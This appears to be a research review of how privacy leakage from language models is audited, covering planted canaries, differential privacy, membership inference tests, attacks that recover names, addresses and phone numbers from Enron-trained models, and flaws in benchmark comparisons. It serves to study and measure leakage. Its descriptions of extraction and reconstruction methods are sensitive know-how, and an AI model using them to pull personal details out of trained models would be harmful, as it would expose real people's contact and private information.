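A firm might keep its fine-tuned model private and release only emails that the model generates. To measure what such emails leak, Mitchell and colleagues generated 100,000 emails with each fine-tuned model. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Gemma 3 12B on those emails and calculated the likelihood ratio between this second model and the base model. The second model never trained on the canaries directly, but it still gave planted ones higher scores than withheld ones.

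| Canary | Copies | μ | Detected at a 1% false-positive rate | Detected at a 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, temperature 2 | 10 | 2.50 | 32.7% | 64.5% |
| Mixed | 10 | 2.04 | 17.2% | 39.4% |
| Synthetic, temperature 0.8 | 10 | 1.87 | 17.2% | 40.2% |
| Real Enron emails | 10 | 1.45 | 12.3% | 31.5% |
| Random tokens | 10 | 0.61 | 2.4% | 17.1% |
| Synthetic, temperature 0.8 | 3 | 0.70 | 2.8% | 16.6% |
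| Synthetic, temperature 2 | 3 | 0.36 | 2.4% | 14.3% |

An older audit, which counts pairs of adjacent tokens in the generated emails, never detected more than 1.8% of canaries at a 1% false-positive rate. The canaries must have left traces too faint for that method, such as slight shifts in wording or topic across many emails. The second model could also reconstruct the endings of some canaries, most often those with a temperature of 0.8. Releasing only generated emails was still substantially safer than releasing the model, and with three copies per canary, detection was only slightly better than guessing.

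The table also gives a reason not to rely on μ alone. If the scores followed two bell curves, a μ of 2.50 would mean detecting 57% of canaries at a 1% false-positive rate, but the actual figure was 33%. The largest μ probably came from a stricter threshold, at which a minority of canaries stood out very clearly.

### Canaries and differential privacy

Early results with canaries made differential privacy look very effective. Carlini and colleagues planted a nine-digit number in a collection of news text and recovered it from an ordinary model, where its estimated exposure was 31. When they trained with differential privacy, the exposure was never above 3.6, even with an ε of a billion or more, which is too large to guarantee any privacy in practice.

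Mitchell and colleagues found that whether an audit detects concerning leakage depends on the canary. They trained the one-billion-parameter Gemma with very little noise and one copy of each canary. The formal guarantee was a μ of about 13,000, or 572 on more realistic assumptions, so it was practically worthless. They trained until the model predicted new emails as well as one without differential privacy. Only synthetic emails then had a measured μ above 1.35, so an auditor using any of the five older designs would have found no concerning leakage. When they stopped training after about half as many steps, the model was less accurate, and only synthetic emails with temperatures from 0.8 to 1.5 stayed above 1.35.

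In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) had already argued that planting random tokens systematically underestimates leakage. People who extract training data find whatever the model memorized best, but random canaries are often hard to memorize. Panda and colleagues added a one-token secret to each of 1,000 texts and planted half of the texts. They used only the target model's loss as the score. On the smallest Qwen2.5 model, at a 1% false-positive rate, the test detected 4.2% of random secrets. It detected 19.2% when the secret was a token that seldom follows the one before it, and 49.6% when the secret was a new token the model had never encountered.

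They then trained GPT-2 with a guarantee of ε = 4. If a membership test does better than a given ε allows, the true ε must be larger, so the test sets a lower limit on the leakage. Tests with new tokens put this limit at about ε = 1, while tests with random tokens put it near zero.

This success depended on adjusting the model only for its predictions of the secret during training. When the researchers included the rest of the text, as a firm normally would when fine-tuning on email, the lower limit fell from 0.84 to 0 in one comparison. The choice of canary also matters less for some models. On a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the test detected 40.6% of random secrets and 43.0% of new tokens. Employees' phone numbers also don't contain tokens that the model has never encountered. Canaries that use new tokens help establish how badly a training method could leak in the worst case,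 but they don't show how much it leaks about a typical employee.

### Whether canaries behave like real addresses

The random draw guarantees a fair comparison between canaries, but *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons to doubt that the result applies to an employee's address. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned models to turn rough drafts into formal emails, some of which ended in a secret four-digit code. The maximum exposure for such a code is 13.3. The figures below are for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters.

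As expected, median exposure rose with the number of copies of a canary, from about 4 with eight copies to the maximum with 16. But moving the same eight copies from the first fifth of training to the last fifth also raised median exposure, from 3.3 to 6.8. Memorization also depended on how many copies the other canaries had. Canaries with two copies seemed not to be memorized at all when every canary had two, but clearly were when some of the others had up to 64.

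The draft had the largest effect. When it contained the code, the model learned to copy the code from there and showed no sign of memorizing it, even after 64 repetitions. The model had to memorize codes that the draft hid. Memorization was intermediate for codes the model could work out from the draft, such as those written there in binary.

In email, a model can easily copy a phone number that also appears in a quoted message and can largely infer a regular company address from the employee's name, but it has to memorize a private address with random digits. A canary with an unpredictable number can reasonably stand in for the private address, but it probably overstates the leakage of the other two. Schwarzschild and colleagues state that their experiments do not calibrate the risk for natural private records.

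The 30,000 canary copies in Mitchell and colleagues' training data may also have affected their main results by making each canary easier to memorize than an isolated secret would be. The withheld canaries protect the test from false alarms, but they can't correct for this.

Planting a passage ten times inflates the leakage figure only when the auditor applies it to secrets that occur less often, such as a remark about someone's illness in a single email. The phone number in a manager's signature may occur in thousands of emails, so ten copies could be too few to represent it. A useful audit would report leakage separately for each number of copies.

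Planting half of a set of real emails would bring the test closer to the people it concerns. Mitchell and colleagues did this with their Enron canaries. In the audit of generated emails, these canaries were harder to detect than the synthetic ones. But the researchers had chosen emails without near copies, so they were unlike much of the corpus. Repeating real emails also increases the risk to the people in them, whereas a firm can repeat invented emails as often as it likes.

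### Testing a model after training

Planting has to happen before training. People outside the company can plant text too, as the news site did with its random numbers, but only if they know in time that someone may train on their text. Spirit's former employees can't add canaries to emails they have already sent, though Google still could.

Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, offer a way to test existing models. They also object that web crawlers can learn to skip planted strings. Their method instead uses random strings already in the data, such as shortened web links, cryptocurrency addresses and hashes (fixed-length codes computed from files). They found 30,637 such strings in the Pile and 23,571 in Dolma, another public training collection.

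The rules for generating these strings are public, so an auditor can make as many new ones as needed. The auditor mixes each real string with new ones of the same kind and checks whether the model ranks the real one unusually high. A model that was not trained on the real string should not tend to rank it above the others. Rossi and colleagues tested this on models with public training data and identified, with no false positives, which collections the models had trained on.

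For email, the method would work best on identifiers such as meeting links and password-reset codes, if the auditor knows how the software generates them. It doesn't help with jane.doe@enron.com, because nobody drew that address at random and the auditor can't generate equally likely alternatives. If an identifier appears in several places, such as a hash in both an engineer's email and a public code collection, a high rank shows that the model trained on the hash, but not that it trained on the email.

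## The view that leakage means recovering the personal detail

A membership test shows whether a model was trained on a text. An employee whose home number appears in a firm's emails is more directly concerned with whether a stranger can extract that number from the model. Lukas and colleagues object that earlier studies counted all memorization without separating private information from public. On this view, membership is at best a proxy for leakage, and researchers should count the personal details that an attacker recovers.

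### Extraction, reconstruction and inference as games

Lukas and colleagues define their three attacks more precisely, as games. A challenger draws records at random from a source and trains the target model on them. The attacker knows the training method and the kind of data, and can get the model's next-token probabilities for any text.

- In extraction, the attacker also knows how many distinct pieces of PII the training data contains, and submits a list no longer than that. The result is the share of the training PII that is on the list.
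- In reconstruction, the challenger picks a random training sentence that contains PII, takes out one piece and masks any others. The attacker sees the text on both sides of the gap and names the missing piece. The result is the chance of an exact match.
- Inference adds a list of candidates, made up of the true piece and others drawn at random from the same source.

For extraction, they also define the attacker's advantage as the attacker's success minus the best success possible without access to the model. Someone who knows that a firm's addresses have the form firstname.lastname can guess many of them correctly without any model, and the subtraction removes those. Nobody can compute that baseline exactly as defined, so experiments need a substitute.

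### Results on Enron

Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron emails, with and without differential privacy. For extraction, they generated about 15,000 texts of 256 tokens from an empty prompt and used software to find the PII in them. For reconstruction, they tried to recover a name missing from a sentence. They had the target model generate 64 candidate names, put each into the gap, and chose the one that gave the whole sentence the lowest perplexity. An older attack uses only the text before the gap and ignores everything after it. The figures are for GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters).

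| Measure | No differential privacy | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction: share of the training PII recovered | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| Extraction: share of the generated PII that was in the training data | 35.4% | 11.6% |
| Reconstruction of names, older attack | 1.8% | 0.04% |
| Reconstruction of names, 64 candidates | 12.7% | 0.6% |
| Inference, 100 candidates | 50.5% | 3.8% |
| Inference, 500 candidates | 34.1% | 1.9% |

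Random guessing would succeed 1% of the time with 100 candidates and 0.2% of the time with 500. Differential privacy removes most of the attacker's success at inference, but the attacker still succeeds at nearly four times the chance rate with 100 candidates and over nine times with 500.

Reconstruction does much worse than inference mainly because the attacker must first generate the right name as a candidate. The attack chose the right name about 70% of the time when it was among the 64 candidates, so it can have been among them in only about a fifth of cases. A better way of generating candidates would recover more names from the same model, so recovery counts, like detection rates, are lower bounds. Further fine-tuning can also sometimes revive details that a model had stopped producing.

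PII that occurred twice as often in the training data leaked about twice as often. Some details that occurred only once leaked from the ordinary models, but none did from the models with differential privacy. On Enron, the model with differential privacy never produced a real phone number. It did produce real email addresses, which are just as long in tokens but often follow from the owner's name, so some of them may have been guesses.

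### The base model as a yes-or-no reference

Any competent model can fill the gap in "Hello ____, I like your homepage johndoe.com" from the web address. To avoid counting such cases, Lukas and colleagues run the same attacks on the public GPT-2 and discard whatever it gets right. For extraction, they discard all PII that appears in 13 million tokens of GPT-2's output, about three times as much text as they generated with each model they attacked.

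This is the base-model comparison of a likelihood-ratio test reduced to a yes or a no. Suppose that GPT-2 gives the right name for a gap a probability of 0.30, its highest for any name, and that fine-tuning raises this to 0.99. The rule discards the case, although the score is 1.19 nats. For another gap, GPT-2 gives the right name 0.29 and a wrong one 0.30, and fine-tuning raises the right name to 0.31, which puts it first. The rule counts this as a leak, although the score is only 0.07 nats. (The figures are invented.)

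Lukas and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can undercount. If an unknown Ohio resident convicted of embezzlement has the same name as a famous actor, the rule discards the case because GPT-2 already produces the actor's name. The rule can also overcount, because GPT-2 has not learned a firm's habits and may fail to produce an address that any model fine-tuned on colleagues' mail would get right. Discarding what a matched reference model recovers would come closer to the formal definition of advantage, since the attacker in that definition knows what such mail looks like.

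The rule also fails if the base model was already trained on the emails, as models pre-trained on the Pile were. A detail that the base model had stored but did not produce would count as a leak from fine-tuning. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) avoid this problem in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* by fine-tuning on medical and legal conversations into which they inserted invented PII.

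### How recovery relates to membership

Lukas and colleagues compare the membership game with an inference game that has only two candidates. In the membership game, the attacker has to decide whether a sentence is from the training data or is a new one from the same source. In the inference game, the attacker has to decide whether a training sentence contains its true personal detail or a random substitute. An attack that wins the inference game also works as a membership test for sentences containing PII. But a membership test works as an inference attack only if it can detect a change of a few tokens, and many can't. In the experiment by Satvaty and colleagues with altered details, existing whole-text scores did little better than guessing.

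The experiments on European court cases compare the two kinds of measurement directly. To test membership, Lukas and colleagues trained shadow models on data from the same source and measured the difference in a sentence's perplexity between two models. This is close to a likelihood-ratio test with a matched reference. Some target models were trained on scrubbed text, in which software had replaced the PII with masks.

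| Training of GPT-2 Large | Membership AUC | Extraction, share recovered | Reconstruction | Inference, 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.96 | 23% | 18% | 70% |
| Scrubbed text | 0.82 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 8 | 0.5 | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| Both | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The membership test and the PII attacks rank scrubbing and differential privacy in opposite orders. After scrubbing, the membership test still works well, but the attacks recover practically no PII. With differential privacy, the membership test is no better than guessing, but PII inference succeeds eight times as often as chance. An auditor who relied on the membership test's AUC would therefore prefer differential privacy, even though scrubbing better protects someone whose name is in a court file.

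The zeros are partly a product of the method, because Lukas and colleagues used the same software to scrub the text and to count leaked PII. A name that the software missed could stay in the training data and also escape the count. If the 8% reflects memorization, it is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.5, because a successful inference attack should give a membership test some power. Either the membership test was weak, or much of the 8% came from general learning, such as which surnames go with which countries. Running the inference attack on held-out sentences would help to settle this, since an attack that relies on general learning would work there too.

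In the ordinary model, reconstruction usually succeeded in sentences with a high membership score. But text generated from an empty prompt had a membership score near zero, even though about 30% of the PII in it came from the training data. The model can put a real name into a new sentence, and an auditor who scored only whole sentences of output would miss that leak. Planted text can show the opposite mismatch. Mitchell and colleagues found that high-temperature canaries were easy to detect but hard to reconstruct.

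### Ranking candidates with a reference model

Reconstruction ends with a choice among candidates, and a reference model can be used there too. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R.R.* (short for "recollect and rank"), give the target an email with its PII masked and prompt it to rewrite the email with the gaps filled. They repeat this 40 times to collect candidates, and then choose the one with the lowest value of

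C = (L − (Lᵣ + b)) / (Lᵣ + b) = L / (Lᵣ + b) − 1

L is the target's average loss on the text from the gap onwards, with the candidate in place. Lᵣ is the same loss under the base model, and b is a constant the attacker chooses. With b = 0, the formula ranks candidates by how far fine-tuning reduced the loss as a proportion of the base model's loss. As b grows, the denominators become more alike, and the ranking approaches one based on the target's loss alone.

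Meng and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 4,000 Enron emails for three passes, then tried to recover 5,836 pieces of PII from 2,000 of those emails. The table gives the share of these pieces for which the attack's first choice was right.

| Ranking rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Phi-3.5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's loss alone | 32.95% | 20.40% | 25.13% | 16.71% |
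| Target's loss minus base model's loss | 27.24% | 15.83% | 17.42% | 7.11% |
| C with b = 0 | 33.00% | 20.40% | 25.11% | 15.74% |
| C with b chosen for the model | 33.31% | 20.61% | 25.38% | 16.71% |

Lukas and colleagues' method recovered 19.1% on the largest Llama model, so nearly all of the improvement comes from better candidates. The reference model adds less than half a percentage point on any of the four models, and for Phi the best results came without it.

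The plain difference in losses is the likelihood-ratio score per token with its sign reversed, and it ranks candidates worst. This is probably because fine-tuning can lower the loss on a garbled name, like the high-temperature canaries, far more than on a common name and still leave it too improbable for the target to produce. Subtraction also discards the base model's knowledge of which names are common, which helps an attacker fill the gap but has to be removed when an auditor wants to know what the target learned from the mail. The target's own probability is therefore a better guide to what someone can recover, although the ratio is better for judging whether training on the mail is responsible.

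These accuracies include any correct guesses that the base model would also have made, so they are not directly comparable with the 12.7% that Lukas and colleagues report for names.

Furukawa and Oprea use the target model as its own reference, so they don't need a second model. They compare a candidate's probability after a prompt about a particular person with its probability after a generic prompt such as "The date of birth is". Common dates are probable after both prompts, so the comparison lowers their rank. Combined with a wider search for candidates, this recovered more PII than standard ways of generating text. Correcting for how common a candidate is may help more here than in Meng and colleagues' experiments, because a date's frequency in ordinary writing is weak evidence of when a particular client was born, whereas a name's popularity is a real clue.

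A likelihood ratio can also guide generation. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, point out that a model may rank the correct next token second or third. Suppose the training data contains "Alice's ID is 123 456 789" but, after "123 456", the target model ranks 6 above 7. An attacker who always takes the top-ranked token fails, although correcting that one digit might be enough to get the rest. Chen and Shokri's method favours tokens that are much more probable under the target model than under a reference model. It recovered some ten-token endings in which one or two of the target model's top-ranked tokens were wrong.

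The paper describes about 90% of training sequences as partly memorized. But its definition includes any ending where the model's first choice is wrong for at least one token, so this doesn't mean that 90% are nearly recoverable. A model will also get some tokens right in text it never trained on. The result does show that counting only the model's first choices misses some of what an attacker with a reference model can recover.

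### Memorization and association in Enron's mail

In *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) compared memorization and association in GPT-Neo models, which were pre-trained on the Pile. They tested memorization by prompting a model with the text before an email address, and association by prompting it with the owner's name. They excluded enron.com addresses as too easy to guess, which left 3,238 name-address pairs. The table gives results for the largest model they tested, which has 2.7 billion parameters.

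| Prompt | Addresses recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 tokens before the address in the training data | 285 | 8.80% |
| The name in an imitation email header | 40 | 1.24% |
| "The email address of [name] is" | 1 | 0.03% |
| A similar prompt that also gives the domain (the part after the @) | 381 | 11.77% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models memorize addresses but are poor at associating them with people, so the risk to any particular person is low. An attacker usually doesn't have the 200 tokens that precede an address in the training data. If that data is public, anyone who finds those tokens can read on to the address.

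When the attacker knows the domain, the language model contributes even less. A simple rule that puts the name into a standard address format recovered 15.75%, more than the model did. With five example addresses from the same domain, the rule reached 46.85% and the model 37.06%.

Huang and colleagues also tested the header prompt on the same number of addresses that were not in the training data, and the model got 0.19% of them right. If those addresses were as easy to guess as the ones in the training data, guessing explains only about a sixth of the 1.24%, and the rest, only about 34 addresses, depends on training.

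Shao and colleagues repeated the test with larger models. With the header prompt, the share of addresses recovered rose to 3.31% (109 addresses) for a model with 20 billion parameters. For 69 of these, the exact combination of header, name and address did not occur in the training data. Shao and colleagues see these 69 as evidence that the model had associated the address with the person, but the model could also have guessed some of them from the name. The best prompt for phone numbers recovered 0.81%.

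### Controlling for clues in the prompt

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that guesses of this kind account for most reported leakage. They measure how much of the answer is already in the prompt:

overlap = length of the longest run of characters found in both ÷ length of the answer

The overlap calculation ignores capitalization, spaces and punctuation. For an email address, it scores the parts before and after the @ separately, leaves out endings such as ".com", and averages the two scores, weighted by length. If the prompt is "The email of Jane Doe is" and the address is jane.doe@acme.com, all seven letters before the @ are in the prompt and the longest match for "acme" is one letter out of four, so the overlap is (7 + 1) / 11, or 0.73. For jd4417@acme.com, it is (1 + 1) / 10, or 0.2.

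Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models in 32 languages, using names, email addresses and phone numbers from the models' public training data. Given the 100 tokens before each detail, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, recovered 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. The average overlap with the prompt was 0.90 for the addresses it recovered and 0.50 for the rest. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Among addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the share recovered was close to zero in every language. For many of the recovered phone numbers, the prompt contained a fax number or extension that differed from the answer by one or two digits.

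The models recovered personal details even less often when the prompt gave the owner's name, alone or with another contact detail, instead of the preceding text. About 80% of the email addresses recovered this way were at large public domains, especially Gmail. The models never recovered a phone number from a name alone. They recovered a few, all in Russian, when the prompt also gave the owner's email address, and each of those addresses contained the phone number's digits.

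Luo and colleagues also applied the prompts to 16,826 cases whose email addresses did not appear in the training data. At every level of overlap, the models recovered these addresses about as often as the ones they had trained on. This is stronger evidence than the overlap figures because it compares training data with similar new data, as a membership test does. High overlap alone can't show that a model did not memorize an address, since a correct answer of jane.doe@acme.com would look the same whether or not the model had memorized it. Correct answers with low overlap are therefore better evidence of memorization, but counting only those leaves out predictable addresses that the model did memorize.

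The researchers then ran eight membership tests on text around email addresses in 25 of the languages. Almost all the AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.60. (They report any AUC below 0.5 as the same distance above it, so 0.50 was the lowest possible result.) The likelihood-ratio test detected 1.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Its reference was BLOOM, an unrelated multilingual model, and the evidence from fine-tuned models suggests that a poorly matched reference can hide a good deal of memorization. Luo and colleagues conclude that the practical risk is limited, but these tests would probably miss a modest amount of memorization.

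Their results cover pre-training on a huge collection of web pages but not fine-tuning, in which a model may train on a small collection of emails several times.

The Enron evidence from Luo and colleagues is less decisive. When prompted with the preceding text, GPT-J, which also trained on the Pile, recovered 333 addresses, or 0.95%. The average overlap was 0.77 for these and 0.55 for the others, a much smaller gap than in the multilingual models. With an average of 0.77, a fair number of the recovered addresses could still have had little overlap. When prompted with only a name, GPT-J recovered 28 addresses, half of them at general domains such as Hotmail. Luo and colleagues give no comparison with unseen addresses for GPT-J, but Huang and colleagues made one for GPT-Neo and found a more than sixfold difference.

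### Real addresses from a blank header

Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, removed the clues. They prompted GPT-J with a blank email header, with nothing after lines such as "From:", "To:" and "Subject:", and generated 5,000 texts. They then checked every address in the output against 86,689 that appear in both the original Enron corpus and the version in the Pile. On average over three runs, the output contained 374 distinct real addresses. Prompting with the first twelve words of actual training emails produced only slightly more, at 413.

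Luo and colleagues also tried prompts without names, such as "Please list some personal email addresses". Their largest model produced only 140 real addresses in 640,000 texts. The contrast probably arises both because a blank header looks like the start of an Enron email and because many Enron addresses recur in signatures and quoted replies.

Checking the output against the training data changes the results greatly. With 5,000 prompts such as "please send an email to", the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo generated an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, of which 27 were real. Counting every string in the right format would therefore overstate the leakage of addresses about sixtyfold. Of 939 strings that looked like phone numbers, 15 were real. For GPT-J with the blank header, about one address in 13 was real.

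Makhlouf and colleagues pooled the results of 63 runs with seven models to see how recovery depends on repetition.

| Occurrences in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14–49 (phone numbers: 14–45) | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| 50 or more (phone numbers: 46 or more) | 26.9% | 26.3% |

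The steep rise looks like memorization, but for email addresses there is another possible explanation. With a blank header, the model has to supply the name as well, so it may produce the names of people who appear often in the mail and build their addresses from the usual pattern. Phone numbers can't be built from names, so the similar rise there is better evidence of memorization. But even a correct phone number can be a guess. If all of a firm's numbers start with the same six digits, only 10,000 endings are possible, and in a large firm many of them will belong to someone.

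### Whether a correct guess is a leak

Makhlouf and colleagues accept that a model may have built an address from a pattern such as first.last@enron.com instead of copying it. They still count it as leakage because it exposes a real person's contact detail. This is the main reply to Luo and colleagues. An employee who starts getting threatening emails has the same problem whether the sender's model memorized the address or guessed it.

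A correct address in a model's reply doesn't show that the model made the address easier to find. Huang and colleagues' simple rule predicted addresses better than the language model when the domain was known, so an attacker with a staff list would gain nothing from the model. Lukas and colleagues exclude such addresses from their definition of advantage for the same reason. But the model does help an attacker who starts with nothing and gets the name, employer and address from a blank header. The address may be a guess, but the name and format came from the training data, and the attacker can test the address by emailing it.

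The distinction also affects what a developer should do. If a model memorized a phone number because it was in thousands of signatures, deleting the repeated signatures should help. If the model built jane.doe@enron.com from Jane Doe's name and her colleagues' addresses, deleting all of her own emails would leave the address just as easy to guess. A filter on the model's output could block both the phone number and the email address.

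The two positions hardly differ on the most sensitive details. Nobody can guess a private address made of a nickname and random digits from the owner's name, so a model that produces one has almost certainly memorized it. The positions disagree about regular addresses, and neither counting real addresses nor limiting overlap shows which of those the model memorized. A matched reference can help, as in the earlier example of two addresses with the same score. An auditor could therefore report how many real details the target produces and how many of those the matched reference also produces.

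## Whether the comparison texts are fair

Advocates of planted text object that a test can tell members from non-members without detecting any effect of training if the two groups differ in some other way, such as date. A random split would largely avoid this problem, but many published results come from datasets without one.

### How an email gives away its set

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on Enron's mail from 2000 and uses mail from December 2001, when the company filed for bankruptcy, as the non-members. A blind classifier, which looks only at the texts and never queries the model, would beat chance by labeling every email without the word "bankruptcy" a member. The likelihood-ratio test would also do well, for much the same reason. Fine-tuning makes the names of projects and colleagues from 2000 easier for the model to predict in any email, so a message from 2000 that the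 model never trained on would also score higher than most of the mail from December 2001.

Dividing the corpus by mailbox causes a similar problem with senders. Each employee has a sign-off, a phone extension and favourite phrases, so a blind classifier can learn from these whose mail is in the training set. The target model learns them too, so it will give a high score to an unseen email from an employee whose other mail it trained on.

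Replies usually quote the messages they answer. If a researcher holds out the last email of each thread, the non-members will be full of quoted text, which a blind classifier can easily spot. But the target model was trained on many of the quoted messages, which raises the non-members' scores and can hide leakage. Differences in date and sender have the opposite effect and make leakage look worse than it is.

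Duplicates can also hide leakage, because a non-member with a copy in the training set scores like a member. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, explain that deleting such non-members creates a new difference between members and non-members, because only one group has been cleaned. For example, if a notice went to 100 employees, a random split will almost certainly put copies in both groups. Deleting every held-out copy then leaves such notices only among the members, and a blind classifier can learn to recognize them. Wang and colleagues cite a classifier that only counts words and still reached an AUC of 0.86 on some sets cleaned this way. They recommend removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it.

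### Weak tests and misleading benchmarks

By early 2024, researchers had reported good results for membership tests on the pre-training data of large models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) got much worse results in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* They ran five tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, taking members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its held-out set. No test had an AUC above 0.6 on any source of text except computer code. The two-model ratio did best overall, but on the largest model its AUC for the Pile as a whole was only 0.56, compared with 0.51 for loss alone.

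Duan and colleagues attributed this partly to how the models were trained and partly to overlap between the two sets. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia articles also occurred in the training data. They attributed the earlier successes to differences in date between members and non-members. In WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, the members are Wikipedia texts about events before 2017 and the non-members are about events from 2023 onwards.

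Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, used such differences alone to tell members from non-members in eight published datasets. Their blind classifiers, which had no access to a model, beat the best reported test with model access on every dataset. The table gives the share of members detected in four of the datasets.

| Dataset | False-positive rate | Best published test | Blind classifier |
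|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against March 2023 | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, February against March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The classifiers were simple. On WikiMIA, looking for dates in the text was enough to detect 52.3% of members, and counting words gave the figure in the table. For the larger arXiv set, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later, which detected 10.6% of members with no false alarms. Even papers one month apart differed, since those from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a label from one conference's paper template.

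These results show that the benchmarks can't distinguish an effect of training from a difference in the texts, though the published tests may still have detected such an effect. They also show why matching the two sets on average isn't enough. Most old arXiv papers may look much like new ones, but the few that are obviously old can supply all the confident detections, and the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate depends on those detections.

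### Fair comparisons on pre-training data

Since then, several groups have built comparisons that largely avoid these problems. The one that required the most computation is in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025). They trained over 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters on text from C4, a public collection of web pages. Each model trained on a random half of a fixed pool, so chance alone decided which texts were members. For each target, they then used 128 reference models to run LiRA, the test that estimates how each text scores under models trained with and without it.

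When models were trained with the usual single pass through an amount of data suited to their size, the AUC peaked at 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and was only 0.553 for the largest model. Since the comparison was fair and the test was about as strong as is practical, weak references can't fully explain why earlier tests did badly on pre-training data.

Decisions about single texts were also unstable. For many texts in the training data, LiRA's chance of correctly identifying them as members was close to 50%, and it varied enough between training runs that the decision could change with the random order of the data. An auditor who trained the same model twice could therefore get different results for the same email.

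Hayes and colleagues also examined the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for a 140-million-parameter model, of which 713 were members. They prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated how likely it was to continue with the next 50. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting even the most extractable member. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between membership scores and extraction, but the models were small and had trained on each text only once.

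Wang and colleagues found a much easier way to get a fair comparison from existing models. Developers usually shuffle the training data, so the texts used before some point in training differ only by chance from those used afterwards. If the developer saved a copy of the model at that point, the earlier texts are members for that copy and the later ones are non-members. On Pythia, blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51, as expected when the two sets differ only by chance. Six published tests had AUCs in the same range on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. None of the six compares the target with a separately trained reference, so the result is only weak evidence about the likelihood-ratio test. With about 1,000 texts on each side, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

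Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMO-DETECT*, instead matched the sets by choosing which texts to include. Their members come from the public training data of OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and their non-members come from the same kinds of source. The researchers discarded any non-member if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences occurred in the training data. They then searched for a set of members that resembled the non-members in vocabulary and, where they had the information, in date and quality. For instance, where OLMo 2's developers had used a quality cutoff, the researchers took members just above it and non-members just below.

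A blind classifier that counts words had an average AUC of 0.50 on the resulting sets. Two of the 18 membership tests tied for the highest AUC, 0.68, and one of them was simply the loss adjusted for compressed length. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the sets, some AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, so a poor choice of comparison texts can matter more than the choice of test. Even 0.68 may be somewhat too high, because only the non-members went through the overlap filter, the one-sided cleaning that Wang and colleagues warn about. Two sets can also share a vocabulary even though one is easier to predict.

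### One document among 50 billion tokens

The strongest evidence on the likelihood-ratio test itself comes from an experiment that also controlled for difficulty. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues re-ran a 50-billion-token stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model. They paired each of 7,814 documents with another from the same source that was similar in length and about equally hard for the model to predict. A coin flip decided which document of each pair went into the training data. For the reference, they used a model the Allen Institute had already released, which was trained on the same data in the same order but without these documents and so was closer to the ideal than any real auditor could expect to have.

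The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents. The model had seen neither document in a pair before, and it then trained once on one of them. Training raised that document's log-probability by 0.022 nats per token more than its partner's. The trained document had the larger increase in 85% of pairs, and the likelihood-ratio score had an AUC of 0.767. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the test detected only 3.8% of members. The typical shift was smaller than the variation between documents.

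Banaei and colleagues also tried references that an auditor might have in practice. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that the model trained on a collection.

| Reference | AUC | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model as it was before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model trained on the original data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
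| The near-ideal reference | 0.767 | 13 |

This supports using matched references, at least for this stage of training. Using the earlier version of the model, which corresponds to a base-model reference, lost most of the signal. Loss alone, with no reference, had an AUC of 0.519. The small numbers in the last column are also encouraging for anyone trying to find out whether a company used a whole mailbox rather than one email in it.

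However, the study also found a large effect on documents the model never trained on. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv papers, and held-out arXiv papers gained 0.042 nats per token. Training on a particular paper added only another 0.023. Part of the score therefore reflects training on similar documents. If an auditor compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, the test would wrongly flag the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time, and adding more papers would strengthen the false result.

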